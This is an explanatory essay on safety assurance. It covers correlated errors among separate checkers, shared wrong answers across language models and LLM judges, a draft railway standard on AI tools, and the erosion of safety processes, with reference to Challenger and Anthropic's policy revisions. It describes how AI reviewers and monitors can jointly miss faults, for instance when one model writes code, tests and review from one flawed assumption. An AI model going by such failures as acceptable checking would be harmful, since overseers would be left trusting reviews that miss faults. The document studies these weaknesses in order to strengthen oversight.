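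Some evidence suggests that outsiders find problems insiders miss. NASA reports that new tools and perspectives revealed potentially severe problems in the Shuttle and the International Space Station well into their operation, although the agency's best engineers had worked on both. The Air Force also said its independent checkers had found errors that others would have missed. But the NASA report relies on the experience of NASA's own independent checking programme, which has an interest in showing its value.

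IEEE suggests calculating the share of all known faults that the verification team found. A low share could mean that the developers were careful or that the checkers were poor, so it is hard to tell from fault counts alone whether independence improves checking. A better test would give the same software to an internal team and an outside team, then compare the faults each found and those that appeared only later in service.

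Until someone does this for machine learning, companies should use their scarce outside experts where commercial pressure is likely to do the most damage. People close to the project can review code and training runs every day. Outsiders should check the hazard rating, approve the pass mark and control the final test, because these tasks require less knowledge of how the network works and a manager with a deadline has the most reason to influence them.

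## Shared errors: when separate checkers miss the same faults

An outside assessor with her own manager and budget can still miss the same fault as the engineer whose work she checks, because some faults are hard for everybody to see. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) mentions an example from railway signalling. Engineers had to translate the permitted routes on a track plan into machine-readable labels, using a rule that covered many different layouts. They made mistakes both in the labels and in independently checking each other's work.

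Multiplying the miss rates of separate checkers gives the correct combined rate only if their errors are statistically independent, which means that a miss by the first checker does not change the chance of a miss by the second. If two checkers each miss 10% of faults and their errors are independent, only 1% of faults get past both.

### Why 10% of 10% is not 1%

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out what happens when different teams write programs to the same specification and some inputs are harder to handle than others. Littlewood and colleagues applied the same mathematics to checkers looking for faults in a single program.

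Let θ be the chance that a checker, picked at random from everyone who could do the job, misses a particular fault. If two such checkers have no contact with each other, the chance that both miss that fault is θ × θ. Some faults are harder to find than others, so the overall chance is the average of θ² across all the faults the program might contain, weighted by how common each one is. The variance of θ is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

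P(both miss) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the probability that both checkers miss a fault if their errors are independent. The second is the variance in how hard the faults are to find. Because a variance cannot be negative, the pair never does better than it would with independent errors, and does equally well only if every fault is equally hard to find.

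Suppose that nine faults in ten are easy and one in ten is hard:

| Kind of fault | Share of all faults | One checker misses | Both checkers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Hard | 10% | 82% | 67.24% |
| All faults | 100% | 10% | 6.76% |

Both checkers miss 6.76% of the faults, which is the square of the average miss rate (1%) plus the variance (5.76%). The second checker therefore removes only about a third of the faults that the first one left. If the first checker misses a fault, there is an 82% chance that it is one of the hard ones, so the chance that the second checker misses it too is 68% instead of 10%. Even ten such checkers would together miss 1.4% of the faults, more than the 1% expected from two independent ones.

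The checkers in this example never spoke to each other. If they also worked from a checklist that left out the hard faults, the result would probably be worse.

A second check can catch more faults if it uses a different method, because faults that are hard to find by reading code may be easy to find by running it. The chance that both methods miss a fault is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of their difficulties. This covariance measures whether the same faults tend to be hard for both methods, and it can be negative.

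Littlewood and colleagues illustrated this with an experiment on railway signalling. Researchers trained computer science students either to read code or to test it, and gave them two simulated signalling programs. Each program contained eight planted faults, drawn from faults the researchers had found at real contractors. The results cover 27 code readers and 36 testers. In the second program, 15% of the code readers missed one fault, compared with 94% of the testers. For another fault, 81% of the readers missed it but only 28% of the testers did. The table shows the share of faults that each combination would be expected to miss.

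| Combination | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, assuming independence | 19.4% | 21.7% |

Using one of each method was the best combination for both programs, and for Program 2 it missed fewer faults than it would have if the two methods' misses were independent. The researchers calculated these figures from individual miss rates and did not observe pairs at work. They had also chosen faults that either method could find in principle, so the experiment provides no evidence about faults that neither can find.

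### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Some safety-critical systems run two or more versions of the same program and compare the results. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control points and signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. In N-version programming, several teams write the program separately and a voting device takes the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions rarely failing on the same input.

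Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million further cases and compared its answers with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

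The 27 programs, which came from two universities about 3,000 miles apart, were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. In two of those cases, eight programs failed. A preliminary analysis found that every shared fault involved programs from both universities.

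Some of the shared faults came from gaps in mathematical knowledge. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, allowed for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with others.

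Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed in 700 cases in a million, and a majority vote of three failed in 40 in a million. The published rates imply that the vote would have failed in only about 1 case in a million if the programs had failed independently.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the experiment. They said that its student programmers had followed a casual process, that the testing was inadequate and that the problem was too small. They argued that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own later experiment with six versions, they removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair was identical.

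In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had counted identical faults but had not tested whether the programs failed at the same time. Faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. They also pointed to a NASA-led experiment whose team had included one of their critics, John Kelly. It used 20 programs from four universities and again found that failures were not independent.

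Knight and Leveson seem to be right about independence, although their reply presents the critics' case through quotations they chose. The critics may still be right that a better process would reduce the number of shared failures, but nobody had tested that with a controlled experiment when the reply appeared. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one small problem they had studied.

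The practical value of separate versions is still disputed. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, found clear evidence that they improve reliability somewhat, but no agreement on how much. *Reliability of Diverse Systems*, by Popov and Strigini, reports that opponents think a company could get similar benefits by engineering a single version better, while supporters reply that this is unproven. Some industries practically require separate versions anyway.

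The safety calculation for the freight train's obstacle detector relies on the same assumption, that the neural network and the conventional image processing fail independently. Suppose each misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 in clear weather and 1 in 10 in fog, and the train runs in fog 1% of the time. Even if their errors are independent within each type of weather, both would miss about 1 obstacle in 9,900, whereas multiplying their average miss rates would give about 1 in 250,000. Testing only in clear weather would not reveal this discrepancy.

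Independence also becomes harder to test as reliability targets get stricter, because there are fewer failures to count. Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

### Test data with the same blind spots

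Developers normally keep test data separate from training data, because a network could otherwise score well on pictures it has already seen. But a train's camera may take 25 pictures a second, and neighbouring pictures are almost identical. If the developers shuffle all the pictures and set aside one in five for testing, nearly every test picture will have a close copy in the training set. Putting each journey entirely in one set or the other avoids this. Even then, if all the journeys took place in the same summer, the test won't measure how the network performs in snow.

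According to iTeh Standards, the draft amendment to EN 50716 ties the effectiveness of training data to how closely the data match reality. The same is true of test data. If a tester reports to a different manager but takes test images from the developers' collection, the tester is organisationally independent, but the tests add very little new evidence.

Labels can also carry an error from training into testing. Suppose the people who mark obstacles in the pictures overlook 2% of them, mostly dark animals at dusk. A network that learns to ignore the same obstacles will match the test labels perfectly while missing 2% of real obstacles. Hiring a second labelling company would help if the first company's staff had been careless, but much less if both companies followed instructions to ignore anything too dark to identify.

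Using the same simulator for training and testing can cause the same problem. If it shows rain in the air but no drops on the lens, neither the training nor the test includes wet lenses. More simulated journeys would make the test result look more certain without correcting this. A few trials with a wet camera on a real locomotive could reveal faults that those journeys would miss.

### AI models that choose the same wrong answer

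Writing a second version of a program used to cost about as much as writing the first. Language models have made it much cheaper, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with writing many versions of the same program. A company can also use one model to write a program, generate its tests and review the result.

Suppose a train's doors may open only when it is stationary. An AI model writes code that opens them when the speed sensor reads zero, although a broken sensor also reads zero. When asked for tests, the same model writes one that supplies a reading of zero and checks that the doors open. Its review then reports that the code passes every test. The code, tests and review appear to support each other, but all three rest on the assumption that a zero reading means the train is stationary.

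Researchers made a similar mistake with conventional software. Knight and Leveson describe two earlier experiments in which researchers counted an output as correct whenever two versions of a program agreed, so they could not have detected an error common to both.

Using a different AI model for the review should help, but perhaps less than one would expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong:

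| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often when both were wrong. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture. Their figures for HELM imply that two models of average accuracy would give the same answer to about 60% of the questions both got wrong, rising to about 74% for two models one standard deviation more accurate. A company that picks the two best models available may therefore get a pair whose mistakes are unusually alike. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection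 between them.

Random guessing is a low baseline for how often two models should give the same wrong answer, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter baseline for GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Each model answers every question five times, and the expected agreement for a pair depends on how often the other models' wrong answers to the same question match. This separates a similarity between two particular models from an error that most of the models make. In a safety check, either kind of agreement would still let the fault through.

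Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges of other models. The judge answers each question itself and marks the other model's answer as correct if the two match. Suppose the judge gets 10 questions out of 100 wrong, and a weaker model gets the same 10 wrong plus 10 more. On 6 of the shared 10, both give the same wrong answer. The judge will then mark 86 of the weaker model's answers as correct when only 80 are. In the study, judges inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and marked down models that were more accurate.

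A larger panel does not necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, so the vote sometimes rejected a correct answer. Eckhardt and Lee's model shows how a vote can do worse than a single model. If each of three models has an 82% chance of getting a question wrong, their majority vote is wrong 91% of the time.

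These experiments used exam-style questions with fixed answers. A safety review is more open-ended, and a reviewer who raises an unexpected question may be more useful than one who gives the right answer. The exact percentages may not carry over to hazard analyses or code reviews. Until somebody measures shared errors in that kind of work, a company should not multiply the miss rates of two AI reviewers to estimate how often both will miss the same fault.

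### What the draft railway amendment would change

Suppliers already offer railway companies AI for both producing work and checking it. *AI in Railway Software*, from the software company Critical Software, promotes a white paper on using generative AI to help write requirements and carry out independent reviews under EN 50716. It recommends separating the roles through tool configuration instead of relying on company policy. That could stop users from approving their own work, but two accounts running on the same model would still have the same blind spots.

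The draft amendment to EN 50716, prA1:2026, covers AI in support tools as well as in the train's own software. The standard sorts support tools into three classes. T1 tools, such as text editors, generate no part of the running software. T2 tools test or check it, so an error in one can hide a fault. T3 tools generate code or data for it, so an error in one can introduce a fault. According to a note in the draft, tools in all three classes may contain AI. A model that writes both the code and the tests would be both a T3 and a T2 tool, so it could introduce a fault that its own tests then miss.

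The draft also clarifies that the standard's table of software architecture techniques, which covers AI, applies to software that runs in service, but not directly to support tools or the production of source code. A supplier could therefore use AI to help write conventional braking software without breaching the table's limits on AI, but would still have to meet the standard's requirements for tools.

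iTeh Standards' summary lists role independence among the subjects of the new guidance on AI support tools, along with checking the tools' output, staff competence and reliable documentation. The amendment would add no new technical requirements. The existing rules on separate roles apply to people, so a designer and a tester could follow them exactly and still use the same AI model.

The draft is more specific about reproducibility, the ability to repeat an earlier result with the same tool. Cloud-based AI tools can change whenever the supplier updates the model or its data. Under the draft, companies should consider keeping local copies and should record the versions of any models, data and outside services a tool depends on. They may need the supplier's help. The record would also show whether two suppliers' products run on the same model, which is otherwise hard to find out. If engineers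 later discovered a blind spot in one version, they could find every review that had relied on it.

None of this is in force, and the text may still change before publication. According to the draft, nobody may refer to it as a European standard yet. CENELEC asked its members to respond by 26 June 2026, and ISS, the Serbian standards body, closed its own vote on 5 June.

### Choosing a check that fails differently

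A second check is worth most when it is good at finding what the first one misses. The usual remedies remove different causes of shared error:

| Remedy | What it separates | What may still be shared |
|---|---|---|
| The same AI model with a new prompt | Chance differences between answers | Nearly everything the model learned wrongly |
| An AI model from another company, with a different architecture | Design and some of the training | Tempting wrong answers, and probably much of the same public text |
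| Separately collected and labelled test data | Places, seasons, cameras and labellers | The specification and the labelling instructions |
| A different method, such as track trials as well as simulation | Which faults are hard to find | The specification |
| People checking a random sample | Mistakes peculiar to AI | Common human misconceptions |

Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy and probably the weakest. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wu and others, who found that a single model's outputs remained similar under new prompts and settings. Using a different model family helps more. Kim and colleagues' figures for the Hugging Face leaderboard imply that when two otherwise average models both get a question wrong, they would give the same wrong answer about 54% of the time if they had the same company and architecture, and about 40% of the time if they had neither in common. The lower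 figure is still about three times the rate for random guessing.

A different method has better experimental support, at least from the signalling programs. Littlewood and colleagues also proved that if two rounds of one method would work as well as two rounds of the other, one round of each works better. For vehicles, however, Bloomfield and Rushby note that it is hard to build an independent guard that does not also rely on AI to perceive its surroundings. A radar or laser sensor could still help, because it detects different signals from a camera and its software interprets them differently.

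Most of these remedies still rely on a shared specification. Knight and Leveson describe an experiment in which the teams worked from three specifications, each in a different language but all written by the same person. A misunderstanding by that person could have reached every team. For the train doors, an engineer who has not seen the code should work out the expected results from the hazard analysis. She would then have a reason to ask what the sensor reads when it breaks.

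Companies that use two AI reviewers will naturally send the cases where they disagree to an engineer. They must also send her a sample of the work that both reviewers approved, because reviewers that make the same error can both approve it. If 1% of those approvals are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the engineer recognises only 60% of such faults, she has an 84% chance of finding at least one. She should make her own judgement before reading the AI's, both to avoid copying its mistakes and to keep the skill that the check depends on.

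A company can also measure how often its checkers miss the same faults by planting known faults in a program, having each checker work alone, and recording who missed which fault, as the researchers did with the signalling programs. The result will underestimate shared misses among faults that nobody has thought of, but it would at least show whether a second reviewer finds anything the first one does not.

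## How safety processes weaken over time

A second reviewer helps only as long as people keep sending her work, and safety routines like this can gradually weaken while a system is in development or use. This is called process degradation. For example, the freight train's operator might start by having an engineer check a sample of the obstacle detector's reports every week. After a quiet year, the checks might become monthly, and later happen only when the engineer has a free afternoon.

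Process degradation differs from what machine learning engineers usually call drift, where a model loses accuracy because its inputs change, for instance when trees grow over a line that was open in the training images. With that kind of drift, staff work as they did before, and retraining may solve the problem. In process degradation, staff change what they do, while the model may be as accurate as on its first day. The two together are worse than either alone, because staff may no longer be properly doing the weekly check that would have alerted the operator to the loss of accuracy.

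### Pressure from cost and workload

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured everyday work as movement inside a space with three edges. Crossing the first makes the company fail financially, crossing the second gives staff more work than they will accept, and crossing the third makes the work unsafe. People keep trying small changes, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of gas molecules. But managers push for lower cost and staff look for less effort, so over time the changes move the work towards the unsafe edge.

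Layers of protection make this weakening hard to see. Someone who skips one check notices no effect, because the other layers still work. But whether skipping it is safe depends on what people in other departments have skipped. Rasmussen's example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The shipyard had added equipment weight, the ship carried excess passengers and overloaded trucks, and operations managers had moved it to a port that needed a different docking procedure while pressing the crew for time. Each decision made sense to the people who made it. Rasmussen thought that if the immediate cause of such an accident had been absent, another would very likely have set it off later.

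He did not treat every broken rule as decay. Instructions usually cover one task at a time, but staff handle several at once, so nobody follows them to the letter. Civil servants can even strike by doing exactly what the rules require. An inspector who only counts violations will therefore learn little about safety, because she also needs to know which ones reduce the safety margin.

Rasmussen based his account on accidents such as Bhopal and Chernobyl. A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduces the drift he described. The simulation has the pressures he identified built into it, so it confirms that his theory is internally consistent but provides little evidence of how often real companies behave this way.

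### Challenger

In her 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined why the people involved don't notice safety processes weakening. A departure from a safety rule comes to count as normal because no accident followed, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. According to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of the book, ten years of research led her to reject the usual explanation that NASA managers had knowingly overridden their engineers to keep to the schedule.

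Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the space shuttle's booster rockets. On several flights, hot gas eroded the rings more than the designers expected. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers recorded the damage and tried to fix it, for instance with heat-resistant putty. They also raised the problem at the Flight Readiness Review, the formal procedure for clearing a launch. Because the shuttle had come back each time, the reviewers came to accept the erosion as understood and tolerable.

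Barkett and colleagues draw four mechanisms from the work of Vaughan and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker. One is production pressure, which makes safety work look like delay. At NASA, where the Challenger launch had already slipped several times, this pressure reversed the burden of proof. Engineers had previously needed to show that a flight was safe, but on the evening of 27 January 1986 the engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had to show that it was unsafe. The forecast was below freezing, and they lacked the data to convince NASA's managers. According to Psych Safety's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)*, a refusal to fly below 53°F softened into a remark that colder weather was "in the direction of badness".

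Past success also gave false assurance, since every safe return made the next approval easier. Structural secrecy occurs when the way an organisation divides its work keeps information from spreading, without anyone hiding it. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005) describes knowledge scattered among separate groups at NASA. Barkett and colleagues' main example of this is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators had long dealt with small anomalies informally because treating each one as a possible crisis was unworkable. People with the authority to act never heard about the anomalies. Finally, independent oversight can erode as checkers grow close to the people they check, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. At NASA, safety engineers answered to the same managers who were under pressure to launch.

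Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven astronauts died. In 2003, seven years after Vaughan's book, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after a piece of foam struck it during launch. Foam strikes had also become familiar, so knowing Vaughan's theory evidently did not protect NASA.

Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster* notes that until 1996 social scientists mostly blamed groupthink, in which a close-knit group becomes overconfident and its members censor themselves. This rival explanation implies a different remedy. If groupthink was to blame, a better-run meeting on 27 January might have saved the crew. On Vaughan's account, years of approvals had already changed what everyone regarded as acceptable by then.

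### What 24 safe flights can show

Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th, and the previous 24 had all returned. If p is the chance of losing the shuttle on any one flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − p)²⁴. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) = 0.117

At 95% confidence, 24 safe flights rule out only loss rates above about 12% per flight. The table gives the chance of 24 safe flights in a row at different loss rates.

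| Chance of loss per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 3 in 100 | 48% |
| 12 in 100 | 5% |

The space shuttle flew 135 times, and two of those flights ended in the loss of the vehicle and crew, a rate of 1.5%. At that rate, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is about 70%. Even if 3% of flights killed the crew, the chance would still be about even.

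Even the 12% is too generous, because the calculation assumes that the next flight resembles the earlier ones, and none of those had launched in such cold. Counting only safe returns also ignores the eroded O-rings, the most informative evidence NASA had.

Past success can be stronger evidence of safety when engineers already have good reason to think a design is sound. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method called bootstrapping, in which a new aircraft type needs strong evidence only for its first year, when few are flying. That year's safe flights then help justify the next year's larger fleet. The method depends on the future resembling the past, and they list software updates among the changes that need a separate argument.

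AI developers change their models often. If a company updates a model every month and each version completes 1,000 tasks without a serious failure, the year's 12,000 tasks would support a limit of about 1 failure in 4,000 at 95% confidence, but only if the twelve versions are treated as one model. The latest version's own tasks support a limit of only about 1 in 330, and the next version will start with no completed tasks. If an update leaves most behaviour unchanged, the older results still have some value. But someone has to show which behaviour is unchanged, and nobody can do that for a trained network by reading the code. Meanwhile, users who have come to trust the model may be giving it harder and riskier tasks.

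### Applying the theory to AI developers

Barkett and colleagues argue that all four mechanisms now operate together at the companies building the most advanced models. Competition among those companies, and between the United States and China, creates production pressure. Good test scores create false assurance, as does each release without a catastrophe, which makes it harder to argue for stricter standards on the next. Safety teams work apart from product teams, and their findings may not reach whoever decides on a release. Oversight is weak because the companies mostly check themselves.

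The paper makes a good case that the pressures exist but offers much less evidence that standards have fallen as a result. Its best evidence is the public testimony of researchers who left AI companies, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders. Barkett and colleagues say that several of these accounts describe standards eroding over a series of releases in which nothing visibly went wrong. The accounts deserve attention, but people who resign over safety are not a representative sample of staff. Barkett and colleagues also concede that AI developers know far more about this danger than NASA did, and that the evidence fits equally well with companies learning under difficult conditions.

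It does suggest that a company that is learning would revise its safety policy when new safety information arrives, whereas one that is normalising deviance would revise it in response to competitors, with wording that grows more permissive. Anthropic's scaling policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks from its models, has had nine dated versions since September 2023, enough for a small test of this distinction.

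### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic's original policy required stricter safeguards as models became more capable, for example if a model became able to help make biological weapons. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the 2023 text, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

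The table sorts the main changes by direction. It draws mostly on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), but the sorting is a judgement that Anthropic might dispute.

| Date | Less demanding | More demanding or more open |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full assessment after six months of improvements to a model instead of three; wider exception if competitors lack equivalent safeguards | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
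| March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | – |
| February 2026 | No general pledge to pause; the strongest safeguards become recommendations to the whole industry | Risk reports every three to six months; published safety goals |
| April 2026 | – | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review of risk reports and must approve the reviewers |
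| July 2026 | Unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 staff instead of all staff with regular clearance | Duty to disclose redactions in the public version |

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the February rewrite. First, the capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, some of the safeguards planned for later models might be impossible for one company, since the research organisation RAND considers the highest of its security levels "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the later safeguards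 to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

Competition explains the lost pledge more directly. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development and the world may be less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

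In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund accept that the competitive problem is real but think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that breaking a public promise would have drawn scrutiny, and that a real pause would have shown governments that the danger was serious. If Anthropic instead reports that the risk is too high and then justifies the release, they expect neither effect. They also fear that other companies will weaken their policies without publishing more in return. Anthropic, they point out, still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

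On balance, however, they came to view the new version favourably. Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

Anthropic must still delay a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research if it cannot make a strong safety argument and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must also delay if all the competitors with such models have strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. Neither condition covers a close race against a careless competitor, when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. In that case, the policy states only that Anthropic would strongly consider pausing.

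Barkett and colleagues' test gives mixed evidence on the February revision. The trouble with the biological tests was new safety information, which suggests learning, but Anthropic ended the pledge in response to competitors, as normalisation predicts. However, if Anthropic is right that the total risk depends on what its competitors do, their conduct is also safety information. The test therefore cannot separate learning from normalisation in this case, and one company's nine versions are too few to show a pattern.

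### Open revision and silent erosion

When a company revises a rule openly, it publishes and dates the new text, gives its reasons and names who approved it. In silent erosion, practice changes but the text stays the same. Uber, for example, kept its ban on phones in force, but its supervisors rarely watched the videos that would have shown an operator breaking it.

Anthropic was mostly open about the February rewrite of its policy. Its board must approve changes, and the company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect. Its website also lists the versions, most with a marked-up comparison. Version 3.0 has none, perhaps because it was a complete rewrite.

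Anthropic had already weakened the pledge less visibly in October 2024. Williams and Freund report that the 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency". In a footnote, Anthropic widened the exception so that it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. It did not list this among the notable changes in its changelog, where it wrote that it was maintaining its commitment. Many readers continued to believe that the pledge was binding, and according to Williams and Freund, the company failed to correct them. Although the footnote was public, this change was closer to silent erosion than anything Anthropic did in February 2026.

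An organisation can be open about a risk and still be unsafe. NASA's engineers documented the O-ring erosion and took it through the proper review, where the reviewers began to treat it as normal. NASA's managers came to believe that the erosion was acceptable, whereas Anthropic undertakes to say when it considers a model's risk significant, even if it goes ahead. Outsiders can at least challenge this, but they cannot tell from a published policy whether staff follow it. Anthropic plans to have a third party check about once a year whether it has kept its main procedural commitments, though this review will not judge the results.

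### Slowing the decay

Rasmussen doubted the two obvious remedies, wider safety margins and safety campaigns. Wider margins often fail because people adapt and use them up, as drivers may do when they get better brakes. Campaigns work only while somebody keeps promoting them. He preferred to show people where work becomes unsafe and let them practise near that point.

Change control can help by sending each proposed change to someone who looks at the whole system before it takes effect. In Critical Software's *Railway Certified Doesn't Mean Safe*, Lucas Sanchez of the rail assessment body CERTIFER says that operators may adapt procedures without realising that the software was built on assumptions about them. On the freight train, change control should cover staffing and the frequency of checks as well as new versions of the network. Moving from weekly to monthly checks would then need a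 reason and a signature. The evidence for this is mainly the experience of assessors like Sanchez, along with accidents such as Zeebrugge in which nobody saw all the changes together. Change control also fails when people don't recognise that they are making a change, or when a check lapses without anyone proposing to drop it.

A reassessment trigger requires a new review at a set time or after a set event. Anthropic, for example, must publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. The company says its earlier thresholds led it to build better filters against weapons misuse, which is useful but self-reported evidence. But it also found the thresholds hard to judge, and Williams and Freund relay the argument that the burdensome consequences of crossing one gave the company a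 reason not to declare that it had. Triggers that anyone can check, such as a date, a new camera or a tenth update, are harder to avoid declaring.

Companies also need to measure the safety process itself. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend safety performance indicators as a systematic way to monitor failures and the smaller events that precede them. Those mostly track the product. For the freight train, measures of the process might look like this, with limits chosen for illustration:

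| Routine | What to measure | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Sample checks of the detector's reports | Share completed on time | Below 90% for two months |
| Retraining the network | Share of new versions assessed before use | Below 100% |
| Review of new versions | Share of deliberately planted faults found | Lower than last year |
| Staff objections | Share answered in writing before release | Below 100% |

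At Uber, a measure like the one in the top row would have exposed the unwatched videos months before the crash, though people might still not have acted on it. No trial shows that such indicators reduce accidents, and Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations can perform risk management as an end in itself. Staff can finish every check on time by doing the checks badly, which is why the planted faults are worth the effort.

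Incident reporting has somewhat better support. Barkett and colleagues recommend a system like US aviation's, where people can report problems anonymously and without blame. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if aircraft keep flying after a fault appears and some repairs are imperfect. The model relies on plausible assumptions and does not compare airlines with and without reporting. Someone independent also needs to review the reports. NASA had plenty of information about the O-rings, but its own reviewers explained it away.

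The same weakness affects dissent. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, offers more than one recipient, promises protection from retaliation and updates its board every quarter. This should help employees who are afraid to speak up, but the Thiokol engineers did speak up, and managers heard their objections and overruled them. Barkett and colleagues would also require a written answer to each safety objection and an appeal outside the chain of managers who want the release. They would also restore the older burden of proof, so that a release advances to the next stage only on positive evidence of safety. These proposals fit the Challenger case closely because it inspired them, and nobody has tested them at an AI developer.

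### A theory without a failure rate

Researchers built this theory from disasters, so they looked for drift in cases where they already knew the outcome. The same objection applies to blaming "inadequate safety culture" for the Tempe crash. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail. But the review covered research that applied the idea of normalised deviance, so it could hardly show how common the problem is elsewhere.

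How well drift predicts disaster depends on how common drift is among organisations that have no disaster. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 organisations have a disaster, and all 10 had drifted beforehand. If 600 of the other 990 had also drifted, an organisation that has drifted has a 1.6% chance of disaster, compared with 1% for all organisations. If only 90 of them had drifted, the chance is 10%. Nobody knows which figure is nearer the truth, but Rasmussen's view that every workplace departs from its rules suggests that many organisations drift without having a disaster.

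The theory is therefore useful for deciding what to record, but a regulator cannot use it to estimate how likely a given AI developer is to have a catastrophe. Logging a skipped check takes little effort, and the log is worth having even if most skipped checks turn out to be harmless.

Barkett and colleagues propose comparing successive versions of companies' safety policies with the dates of incidents and competitors' releases. Williams and Freund count 12 companies with such policies, so there are policies to compare. The people who code each change as stricter or looser should not know its date, or they may find the pattern they expect. Such a study could show whether written standards change after competitors' releases. Checking whether practice has drifted from the written policies would require access to the companies' internal records.

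## Safety cases and their outside review

Outsiders who cannot see a company's internal records can still ask it to write down why it thinks its system is safe, usually as a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. Britain's offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha explosion, its railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham crash, and its high-rise housing sector after the Grenfell Tower fire.

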